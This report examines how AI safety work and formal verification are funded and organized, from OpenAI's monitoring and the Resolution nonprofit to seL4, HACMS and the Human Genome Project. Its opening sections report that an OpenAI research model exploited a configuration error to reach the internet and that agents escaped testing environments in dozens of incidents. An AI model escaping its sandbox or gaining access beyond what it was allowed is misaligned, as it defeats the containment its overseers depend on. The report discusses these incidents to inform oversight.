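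An outside contractor might have designed much of this but could not have deployed it, because the detectors need access to an unreleased model's internals, and whoever operates Control Room needs the authority to stop other people's experiments. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, by OpenAI's estimate, so a company spending $500 million a year on that work would pay another $100 million, about the cost of the whole Great Refactor.

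OpenAI also lost time. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's managers could order such pauses themselves, while a government institute could only recommend them.

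Nearly all of this is OpenAI's own account, and it describes repairs made after a break-in. Outside reviewers also found gaps in one of the company's internal monitoring systems. EconoTimes reported that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments. The episode is good evidence that a company can build and install a safeguard within weeks once its managers consider the problem urgent, but much weaker evidence that they will consider it urgent before something goes wrong.

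OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Outside parties test its most capable models, but the company still judges for itself whether the evidence is good enough to continue.

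### Why Resolution stayed outside

The AISI researchers who founded Resolution, which they first called Sequent, did so by joining with Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. In their launch announcement, the founders concede that joining an AI company would have solved several problems, including access to models, security and knowledge of what is happening in training. They gave two reasons for not joining one.

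The first is headed "We might need to yell". Resolution wants to find methods that would give people good reason to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, that it will be safe. It also wants to learn whether such methods are impossible or very hard to get. If the researchers find only obstacles, the founders write, "it is easier to be loud from the outside." An employee who reached the same conclusion would have to persuade the managers whose product it threatened, and might need their permission to publish.

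The other reason is what they call the pull to uniformity. They believe safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. In their view, the companies mostly react to failures, using methods that work but give little insight into when they will stop working. A model might behave well in every test its developers can run and then behave differently on a task that takes months in the outside world. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect good behavior to carry over from tests to such tasks.

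One of its bets is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can tell which is right. The theorists want to prove that, under stated assumptions, enough debate training would reduce the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to bring actual training closer to the theorem's conditions.

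Someone who joins a company to do this work can easily end up on the next model's urgent problems. After an emergency like the one in July 2026, a company seems unlikely to spare many engineers for theory. Uniformity can also be a major drawback because, as in a DARPA manager's portfolio, backing several teams helps much less if their methods are likely to fail together.

The founders have an obvious interest in describing the companies' research as narrow, and they give no count of the bets. But OpenAI partly agrees with them. It says companies "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful inquiry, and it wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods fail. Other theorists have chosen to work outside the companies. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, is a nonprofit. Its founders, who include cryptographers, want designs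 whose safety properties people can analyze before deployment, because testing cannot rule out whole classes of failure.

### One large organization

Small nonprofits are also independent, so the founders needed another argument for a large one. They aim to have 40–80 full-time staff within two years, which is large for a group focused on alignment theory.

One argument for putting teams inside AI companies is that the research areas depend on each other. For example, learning theory might show when in training a model's behavior is easiest to influence, while debate might show what to influence it toward. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organizations that exchange ideas every six months will get six exchanges, while people in the same building can have that many in a week.

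Resolution expects AI companies to demand serious security before they share their most advanced models, and the cost of that security does not grow much with the number of researchers. At $4 million a year, it would cost a ten-person nonprofit $400,000 per person and an 80-person one $50,000. The founders also plan to have AI models do much of the mathematics and experimentation, which takes a lot of computing power and a good engineering team.

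Resolution has a federated structure, meant to keep what works in small teams. A handful of research directors each run their own area, with wide freedom over its direction, culture and hiring, and report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. The teams share security and funding, and the founders hope that when one team finds a flaw in automated research, the others can fix it too.

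Resolution could fail in the way its founders fear, because everyone still works under one chief scientist. The founders admit that urgent work could make their teams converge, as it does in a company, and that they may take experienced people whom other new organizations need as founders. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, so it will take from the supply of experienced people without adding much to it.

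### The $160 million grant

In July 2026, about a month after the launch, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is larger than IFP's estimate of total spending on technical AI safety in 2025. Resolution writes that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

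The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Committing two-thirds of the money and naming conditions for the rest is one way for Coefficient to get around Convergent Research's difficulty in combining an early test with a fully funded budget. But the conditions concern Resolution's growth, so it could presumably meet them even if none of its theories had worked yet.

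Resolution resembles an FRO in being a nonprofit with a full-time team and a large grant, which would pay for three to eight of Convergent's typical projects, but it differs in almost everything else. It has no single product and no closing date, and its founders are preparing to raise at least ten times their original target of $100–150 million if the early work goes well. An FRO can check whether people use its tool, whereas Resolution might do its job by showing that a promising approach cannot work, a valuable result that would leave no tool to install or maintain.

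Resolution also differs from an FRO in how it manages people. An FRO's director assigns tasks, whereas Resolution recruits directors by offering them freedom. Under Aghion and colleagues' model, that freedom suits early research but not checking translated code. The part of Resolution most like an engineering-heavy project is its software for automated research. The founders hope to share this software with similar organizations, but they don't yet know whether the security rules that come with access to frontier models will allow it.

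### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later both leaders had resigned, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

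OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the 20% of the company's computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team received an ordinary share of the company's budget, which managers reassessed every quarter and which never came close to 20%. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage stopped its more ambitious projects.

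Nobody had defined the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still claimed to be keeping the pledge.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The sources disagreed mainly about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and so lost the influence to argue for the team's share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. In either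 case, the team's budget depended on its leaders' standing with management.

In reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about future ones. That was a defensible research strategy, but it differed from the one OpenAI had announced the year before. By August 2024, another cofounder, John Schulman, and several safety researchers had also left, as Fortune (2024) reported.

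Two years later OpenAI's spending on safety did reach roughly 20%, but only as a share of the computing it monitors. OpenAI could not safely keep training its models without that monitoring, whereas it could release its next product without Superalignment's research. A funder can expect an AI company to pay for safeguards that its own work requires. Research that might matter only for a later system, or might suggest stopping that work, is much more likely to be cut.

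The law can make some commitments harder to drop. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its safety and security practices fit California's frontier AI law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). Legal duties like these give a company a reason to keep its security and testing staff even when managers lose interest. They would have done little for Superalignment, since neither the law nor the code guarantees a research team a share of the company's computing power.

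### The October 2026 dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company gave no details, but said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three gave a different account, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Talking to METR was his job, he said. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing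 anything. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three also wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since careless handling of security details could help an attacker. But the company wrote the policy, investigated the breach and decided the punishment, and it can keep the evidence secret. A team inside an AI company has to accept that arrangement.

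The dispute is also bad for outside reviewers, whichever side is right. If Korbak's account is correct, other employees have reason to be guarded when talking to METR, and if OpenAI's account is correct, the company has reason to tell reviewers less.

### Access for outsiders

The obvious compromise is to give independent researchers access to a company's models and staff. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in by bringing in METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR published a detailed report in late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the incident. So outsiders can quickly do serious work on a company's internal systems when the company wants them to.

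That last condition is the weakness, because a company that invites reviewers can also decline to invite them back, and a group whose research depends on access may hesitate to raise the alarm. An agreement signed in advance would help. It could name the models and records that researchers may see, set a fixed term, and let them publish after a short review for security problems. Someone other than the company should settle disputes about what counts as sensitive, because otherwise the company could use that label to withhold inconvenient findings.

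Even a good agreement may not give an outside research group access to the most advanced models. Resolution's founders warn that a company may be unable to share a model if others also have a say in who gets access. A group that does get access will have to accept some of the secrecy that made its members prefer to work outside the company.

Many engineering projects don't need the access that a team inside an AI company has. Improving a proof checker or translating a software library doesn't require an unreleased model's weights, and Google and Anthropic have no special right of access to the open-source code they work on.

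### Company money and company shares

AI companies can also pay outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, the research fund that AISI set up, which was about a fifth of the fund's total. OpenAI writes that its money does not influence the selection process and only pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. This is much better than having a company choose its own critics. But the fund's typical grants are £50,000 to £1 million, so it can support many theorists but hardly any engineering teams.

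Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, has made a larger gift. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that the company will provide computing power worth $50 million a year for five years. Academics can use it to train and study their own models, but it doesn't give them access to OpenAI's unreleased models or pay salaries.

Philanthropy may be less independent of AI companies than it looks, because much of the new money may come from wealth those companies created. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If 1% of that went to technical AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, four times IFP's estimate for 2025. Stan points out that Redwood,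 which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations.

Resolution also hopes to draw on this money. Its founders mention the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the donations that could follow Anthropic's listing.

If share prices fall because AI progress has slowed, safety researchers may have less money but also more time. It is worse if they fall because a model has caused a disaster, since outside investigators then lose funding just when people need them. Donors who still hold the shares also have a personal reason to dislike a grantee who says the company should stop training.

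Both problems shrink once a donor has sold the shares and committed the money. A nonprofit with five years of cash can publish a finding that halves a company's value and still pay its staff the next month. Resolution's $108 million base partly protects it in this way, but Coefficient is its only funder so far, and the larger sums it wants to raise next are the most likely to come from AI shares.

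## Formal verification: who carried proofs into working software

A verification team can set a goal years ahead and know for certain whether it has met it, because a proof checker can confirm whether a proof is finished. If funders can fix goals in advance in any field, they should be able to in this one. But a finished proof protects nobody until people run the software it covers, and most of the field's best-known projects needed a second or third institution to get their software into use.

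### Proving seL4

An operating system's kernel is the part with complete control of the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and leaves jobs such as managing files to ordinary programs, so there is less code for an attacker to exploit and less to prove correct. In 2004 Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein of NICTA, a government-funded Australian research institute, set out to build a microkernel called seL4 and prove its code correct. According to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, they also wanted it to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time.

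They met both goals in 2009. To divide the work, they wrote out hundreds of theorems and marked each unproved one "sorry". They measured progress by the number of sorries, but this was a poor measure because the number went up whenever they discovered another property they needed to prove.

The team also changed the specification during the first main stage of the proof, making about 300 changes to the high-level version and 200 to a more detailed one. Roughly half of these fixed bugs in the design, and the rest made the proof easier. A contract that froze the specification in 2004 would have paid the team to prove the wrong things, even though the overall goal never changed.

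The proof was also better than testing at finding mistakes. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof found another 144.

### What a verified line costs

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, from the team that built seL4, puts the whole effort at about 25 person-years. The team verified 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out mainly the code that starts the machine, so the rate was

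7,500 lines ÷ 25 person-years = 300 lines per person-year.

This total includes a lot of work that nobody has to repeat. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) divides a slightly lower total into two person-years to build the kernel, 11 to prove it correct and nine to improve the proof tools. Counting only the 11 person-years of proof gives about 680 lines per person-year. The team thought it could do the whole job again in less than ten person-years.

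Other projects had very different rates. Fisher and colleagues report that a small hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine) took one person-year for 2,000 lines, while a browser sandbox took nearly two person-years for 100 lines.

Size probably makes things worse. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts together two findings, mostly from seL4. Proof effort grows in line with the length of the proof, but the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. If specifications grow in line with code, and a project of L lines took P person-years, then a project of n lines should take

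P × (n/L)² person-years.

seL4 took 20 person-years of proof work for 10,000 lines of code. If effort grows with the square of code size, a library of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. The Great Refactor's 100 million lines would take 200,000 person-years if they came in 10,000 small libraries, and 2 million if they came in 1,000 larger ones. One kernel is weak evidence for these estimates, but they are consistent with practice in the field, where people verify small components and isolate everything else.

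The seL4 proof also needed upkeep, so somebody had to keep employing people who understood it. In one case the team changed less than 5% of the code to add a feature, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The proof grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 as the team added features and proved more properties.

### When seL4 lost its host

The seL4 team had already spun out a company, Open Kernel Labs, in 2006, and General Dynamics bought it in 2012, according to InnovationAus' *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*. The technology went into 2 billion mobile devices, but the deal brought no continuing royalties, and the Australian office later closed. seL4 itself was proprietary until 2014, which the seL4 Foundation says held back adoption.

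In 2015 NICTA became part of Data61, a division of Australia's national research agency, CSIRO. In May 2021 CSIRO disbanded the seL4 team. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* quotes a spokesperson describing formal methods as "a mature area of technology" and reports the spokesperson's view that the field had good support elsewhere. CSIRO was also shifting its money toward AI. Heiser said in iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* that more than half the team had already gone in the previous 12 months. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) then paid the remaining dozen or so people for six months.

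In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser argued that the work was far from finished. Nobody had verified seL4 for multicore processors, which most computers now have. The proof for a new real-time version was still under way. CSIRO had returned US Air Force funding for research on stopping programs from leaking secrets through the time they take to run.

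By then seL4 had another home, the seL4 Foundation, which the developers and several companies had set up under the Linux Foundation in April 2020 to look after the code. Heiser (2022) reported in a conference talk, *The seL4 Report*, that the foundation's membership grew strongly in the two months after CSIRO's decision. The people who had led the proofs founded Proofcraft to sell verification work. Others joined Kry10, which builds products on seL4, and the research group stayed at UNSW.

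CSIRO was right that others would keep seL4 alive, and Heiser was right about the research. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that Proofcraft finished the main correctness proof for the real-time version in 2026, on one type of processor. *A Strange Attractor* still lists the multicore version as unverified. An intact team might have finished both proofs years ago, but nobody can know.

The foundation's own income would not pay for much of this. In mid-2025 its chief, June Andronick, proposed moving it out of the Linux Foundation because members had to pay fees to both. Under the new fees in Andronick's *seL4 Foundation Update*, a company with 100–499 staff would pay about $12,300 a year, down from $20,000. A hundred such members would bring in $1.2 million, enough for a handful of engineers. seL4 has a permanent home but still depends on contracts for its larger projects, such as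 the next step of the real-time proof, which DARPA is paying for.

### HACMS

DARPA had first put serious money into seL4 a decade earlier, through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from about 2011 to 2016. The program aimed to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, was later named to run ARIA.

DARPA divided the aircraft work among several teams. The seL4 team supplied operating systems. Galois, a formal methods company, designed languages that generate memory-safe C code. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota wrote tools to check whether facts about the components together implied a guarantee about the whole aircraft. The teams first tried everything on a cheap quadcopter whose code they could all see. Boeing's engineers then applied their work to the Unmanned Little Bird, a military helicopter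 that can fly without a pilot.

DARPA also hired professional hackers, the Red Team, and gave them the source code and six weeks with the unmodified vehicles. The hackers took control of the quadcopter in flight. They also got into the helicopter's flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident about the helicopter.

Three 18-month phases followed, each ending with another attack. In the first, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would ignore any message without the right credentials. The Red Team could not break in, though the quadcopter had lost some features, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation.

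Nobody could rewrite all of a helicopter's software that way. In the second phase, the researchers used seL4 to divide the onboard computer into sealed compartments, with the flight-critical code in one and an unverified camera program in another. This time they gave the Red Team full control of the camera's compartment. The Red Team wrecked the camera program but could not reach anything else. In the last phase, the Red Team tried again during a flight with two test pilots aboard. The camera program kept crashing and restarting, but the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

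The tests did not cover attacks on the hardware, and most of this account comes from people who ran the program. But the researchers later let outsiders attack the quadcopter at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, and no attack succeeded.

HACMS is good evidence for fixed goals that don't depend on predicting how the work will go, unlike the milestones that Convergent regretted. DARPA set the dates and a pass-or-fail outside test, which was to keep the Red Team out, and let the researchers decide what to verify. The helicopter's first flight test came 18 months early.

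### Why the armed forces did not pick it up

DARPA had planned for transition from the start, so it gave each open vehicle a military partner. In the third phase, researchers studied how to use their tools in ground robots, satellites, ship controls and networked weapons. Every study produced a report, and some included a small demonstration. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, which would force suppliers to learn how to produce them.

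Proofs mostly did not make it into working software. DARPA has applied formal verification tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016. But *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) calls the American successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". That assessment is more credible because Mills, the Army's adviser to DARPA's director, strongly favors the technology.

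In 2025 DARPA began paying part of the cost of transition. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes the first project, which will spend about 24 months applying the tools to the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone and recording the money, time and expertise required. Managers of a weapons program would want those figures before committing, and they will get them more than a decade after HACMS ended. The Air Force picked the Reaper because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there, so other programs may find the tools harder to adopt.

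Part of the trouble is circular. According to a panel announcement in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), companies won't invest in maturing the technology without a market, the market won't grow until regulators require the technology, and regulators won't require it until it is mature. A research program with an end date is poorly placed to break this cycle.

Andronick has made some progress in Europe. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will soon set security requirements for products with software, and the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would have had to produce extra, weaker evidence, for example by running a tool that looks for memory errors. Andronick proposed three additions to the standard, and the drafters accepted them. This committee work is slow, and it needed someone who was still involved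 years after the original proof.

### CompCert and Project Everest

A compiler bug can make even a correct C program misbehave. Xavier Leroy, at the French public research institute Inria, built a C compiler called CompCert and proved that the machine instructions it produces behave as the original program does. Fisher and colleagues put the effort at three person-years, while A Strange Attractor puts it at six.

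Outside researchers tested CompCert and many other compilers with a program they wrote to generate random C code, and found 325 bugs in total. The bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its assumptions about the hardware. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case where the verified part produced wrong code.

Inria lets people evaluate CompCert for free and requires commercial users to buy a license, which gives the compiler income that a purely free product lacks. But code compiled with CompCert runs 7–12% slower than code compiled with the free compiler GCC at ordinary settings, and few programmers will pay for slower code. CompCert has found users in a few safety-critical fields such as aviation, where companies already spend heavily on proving to regulators that their software is safe.

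Project Everest was more ambitious. Microsoft Research, Inria and several universities wanted to verify all the software behind a secure web connection. One part, miTLS, implements the whole protocol that browsers and websites use to set up the connection. miTLS took ten years and has had little use. According to A Strange Attractor, one reason is that programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with it.

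The other part, HACL*, is a library of individual encryption routines, and it did much better. A developer can replace one routine with a verified one without changing the rest of the program. WireGuard, software for private network connections that is now part of the Linux kernel, started doing this in 2018. In tests reported in WireGuard's *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations*, the HACL* routine used about 10% fewer processor cycles on one laptop than the routine it replaced. The Firefox browser also adopted HACL*, although the library's automatically generated code caused some difficulty because it did not match the style of the rest of Firefox's code.

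Everest reached millions of users through its smallest pieces, but the complete system, which would have justified a large integrated team, went mostly unused. The Great Refactor's staff could avoid miTLS's problem by leaving each library's interface unchanged, even where a cleaner design would be easier to verify.

Users can also assume that "verified" covers more than it does. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a newer library with verified parts, produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of computer. The bug was in an unverified fallback routine. Symbolic Software (2026) asked whether people in the field habitually overpromise. seL4 has the same weakness. Its developers recently had to fix security problems in code outside the proofs, including some that Anthropic had reported. As AI gets better at finding bugs, attackers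 will target the unproved parts, and somebody has to maintain those in the ordinary way.

### Amazon's automated reasoning group

Amazon's cloud customers write rules, called policies, about who may see or change their data. When Byron Cook joined the company in 2014, customers liked how flexible the policies were but couldn't tell whether they had written them correctly. Cook's group first defined mathematically what a policy means, then built tools that let customers check their own. Customers then asked how they could know that Amazon's software followed the same definition, so the group proved that it did.

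The software that interprets policies runs more than a billion times a second, Cook said on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. At that rate, a one-in-a-trillion error would occur about every 17 minutes. Testing is nearly useless against errors that rare, so a proof was worth the effort.

Cook's colleagues have also proved properties of a new hypervisor and of the code that sets up secure connections to Amazon's services. The tools find the proofs automatically only for the connection code. Cook guesses that the hypervisor team had about one formal methods expert for each engineer. On seL4, the proof took more than five times as much work as building the kernel. This rough comparison suggests that later teams benefited a lot from the publicly funded tools.

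The Amazon group worked on whatever worried customers or engineers, apparently without a ten-year goal, and Cook says that its separate proofs are now starting to connect. This approach, the opposite of the seL4 team's, suits a company because each proof is useful on its own, while a half-finished kernel proof offers no such guarantee.

Company teams can also accept a weaker guarantee from a tool that fits into programmers' daily work. Facebook's Infer checks a proposed code change in under ten minutes but rules out only a couple of common kinds of bug. Fisher and colleagues report that one Amazon engineer persuaded coworkers to try a formal method by calling it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

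Some of this work helps outsiders. Galois and Amazon proved two widely used encryption routines correct. The code is identical to that in Google's BoringSSL library and very similar to OpenSSL's, according to *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (Boston, Breese and colleagues). By then, Galois had spent five years on such work for industry (Dodds, 2022, *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*). But Amazon chooses what to verify, and it has little reason to prove anything about a water utility's control software.

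Amazon had no problem moving proofs into working software, because the people who wanted the proof also owned the code and ran the service. DARPA needed Boeing, then a military program office, then a regulator to make the same transition.

### How much the Lean FRO added

Lean began at Microsoft Research, and volunteers built a large library of mathematics in it during the ten years before it got its own nonprofit, the Lean FRO. In 2022, a year before the FRO was founded, they finished using Lean to check a difficult theorem by the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze. Convergent's staff chose Lean partly because they saw that mathematicians found it useful for trusting one another's proofs.

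The FRO therefore deserves little credit for Lean's basic design or its first users. Marblestone and colleagues list later successes that used Lean, such as Google DeepMind's silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and Harmonic's gold-level score in 2025. DeepMind's result came only about a year after the FRO began, so it must have depended heavily on the earlier work.

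The FRO's contribution was to expand Lean's staff from two main developers to 20 engineers. Demand from AI companies rose at the same time, and Microsoft or Amazon might have hired people to meet it. But a company would have had less reason to fix things that mattered only to mathematicians, and two developers could hardly have supported everyone who now relies on Lean. Taking over a product that already had devoted users and too few engineers was much less risky than starting from nothing, and the Great Refactor's funders would not have that advantage.

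The hard part, funding Lean's engineers after the FRO closes, is still to come. An FRO founded in 2023 would usually close between 2026 and 2030. Twenty engineers would cost about $7 million a year at the midpoint of Convergent's cost range. Marblestone and colleagues describe mathematicians adopting the free software as Lean's route to lasting use, but this leaves open who will pay for the work. If a successor charged what the seL4 Foundation planned to charge its top members, about $123,000 a year, it would need 57 such members. A few large donors like Amazon are more realistic, although they would have more influence over what the engineers work on.

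### Cutting the cost with AI

All these institutions were shaped by the cost of proofs, which AI is reducing. In the High Voltage project, Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. are trying to verify the 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that WireGuard uses to set up a connection. RAND, a research organization, came up with the project and is paying for it. Researchers had already proved that WireGuard's protocol is secure, according to WireGuard's *Formal Verification*, but a C implementation of a secure protocol can still contain mistakes.

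At seL4's rates, 1,200 lines would take roughly two to four person-years. Galois' *High Voltage* states a goal of days or weeks. Galois will have AI models use Rocq, an older proof system with established tools for C, while Math, Inc. will attempt the same proof in Lean, whose tools for C are newer. The project's managers will publish either a proof or a detailed list of what stopped them, and they count both as success. The project can therefore hardly fail, but this is a sensible way to set a goal when nobody knows how good the models will be. Neither team appears to have published a result yet.

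Galois' *Metron*, funded by ARIA, measures how well AI models do on real verification work. Earlier tests relied on textbook examples, which a model may have memorized. Experts from Galois, the Kestrel Institute and Kry10 are writing new problems for Metron based on industrial systems and keeping them secret. They are releasing the testing software openly so that AI companies can train their models to do better.

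If the effort of verification does rise with the square of a program's size, a hundredfold reduction in effort would let the same team verify a program only ten times as large. A Strange Attractor predicted that AI would speed up the work by a factor of three to ten over the next few years. At that rate, verifying the 55,000 lines of the zlib library would still take at least 60 person-years. A general-purpose model has since produced a proof about zlib. It covers only one property, far short of a complete proof of the C code, but the forecast already looks too pessimistic.

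Cheaper proofs would also change which institution a funder needs. A project that takes 60 person-years needs an employer that can last several years. A contractor could do one that takes six person-years, and most of the money could then go to getting people to use the result.

### A sample of survivors

On this record, public research institutes were best at producing the first proof. Both seL4 and CompCert came from them, and Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of these two systems was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. DARPA was best at demonstration, which required a verified kernel, a code generator and a helicopter, because no single team had all three. Amazon was by far the best at putting proofs into daily use. seL4's foundation and small companies have continued to maintain it after a national research agency lost interest. The Lean FRO has done well at turning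 a research tool into a product but has yet to hand it over.

People remember all of these projects because they worked. In the 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of the Unix operating system. After five person-years it had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. Another project from that time, the Provably Secure Operating System, never completed any substantial proof of its code. Nobody has counted how many public institutes started a verification project that produced nothing usable, so two famous successes are weak evidence of the odds.

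Timing also muddles the comparison, because Amazon's group started ten years after the seL4 team and had much better tools. Programs that solve large logic puzzles do much of the routine work in modern proofs. On the same computer, the best one from 2011 solved a set of 80 problems about 25 times as fast as the best one from 2002. A company that tried to verify its software in 2004 might well have given up, and a public institute starting in 2014 would have looked more efficient than NICTA did.

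The cases where verified software failed to get into use are more informative, because the proofs existed and the tools worked. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 blames the field's own habits, including building tools that are painful to use and preferring to stay in the lab rather than support customers as their systems change. Kry10 sells that kind of support, so Dehnel-Wild has an interest in saying this, but miTLS and HACMS both fit the description. A funder choosing between another proof and three years of engineers to help people install software that is already verified should probably pay for the engineers.

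## Genomics: one team or many, public or private

Genome sequencers could measure their progress almost as reliably as verification teams can check a proof, because anyone could count how much DNA they had read. Genomics also offers a comparison that verification lacks, because a public network of laboratories and a private company worked toward the same result for about three years. Their record is evidence on whether a funder should back one team or several and on who should own the product.

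DNA carries information in the order of four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means reading that order. Machines read short fragments of DNA, and software joins the fragments where they overlap.

### Many centers, then five

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all three billion bases of human DNA, began in the US Department of Energy. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's rules on sharing data, traces the department's interest to its long-running research on radiation and mutations. In the mid-1980s Charles DeLisi, the head of its health research office, thought of a dedicated genome project while reading a draft report on detecting inherited mutations. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) joined and soon became the larger funder. According to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*, the two agencies spent about $3.8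 billion between 1988 and 2003, with just over a quarter coming from the department.

The better-known figure of $2.7 billion is in 1991 dollars. It appears in the *Human Genome Project FAQ* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project. Either sum covers much more than reading human DNA. According to *Personalised Medicine*, the money also paid for maps, new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics. The project finished in April 2003, ahead of its 2005 deadline. It covered about 99% of the gene-rich part of the genome with roughly one error per 100,000 bases, a tenth of the error rate it had targeted.

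At the start, no sequencing method was fast or cheap enough, so NIH funded many. Schloss, who ran NHGRI's technology grants for years, describes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* how the agency set up a separate review panel because officials feared that ordinary reviewers would dismiss the work as data gathering. In 1995 NHGRI held a competition for pilot projects, which would sequence about 3% of the genome and show which groups could handle the rest. About 20 centers in six countries contributed to the draft genome, but by 1999 five of them were doing most of the sequencing.

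By then sequencing had become factory work. Scientists from the project visited a Motorola phone factory in Illinois to see how an assembly line checks quality at every step. Richard Myers, who led a center at Stanford, recalled that it was "really hard to combine production with development", because any change to the method disrupted output. A center needed a development team separate from the production team but close enough to know which step was slowing the work. The Great Refactor would face the same problem, because engineers can't translate libraries while they are improving the translation system.

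The public project began as a portfolio and became something closer to a few large organizations, which fits the S-curve argument for DARPA-style programs. The genome was also easy to divide, which helped. One center could take chromosome 22 while another took part of chromosome 7, and a delay at one did not stop the other.

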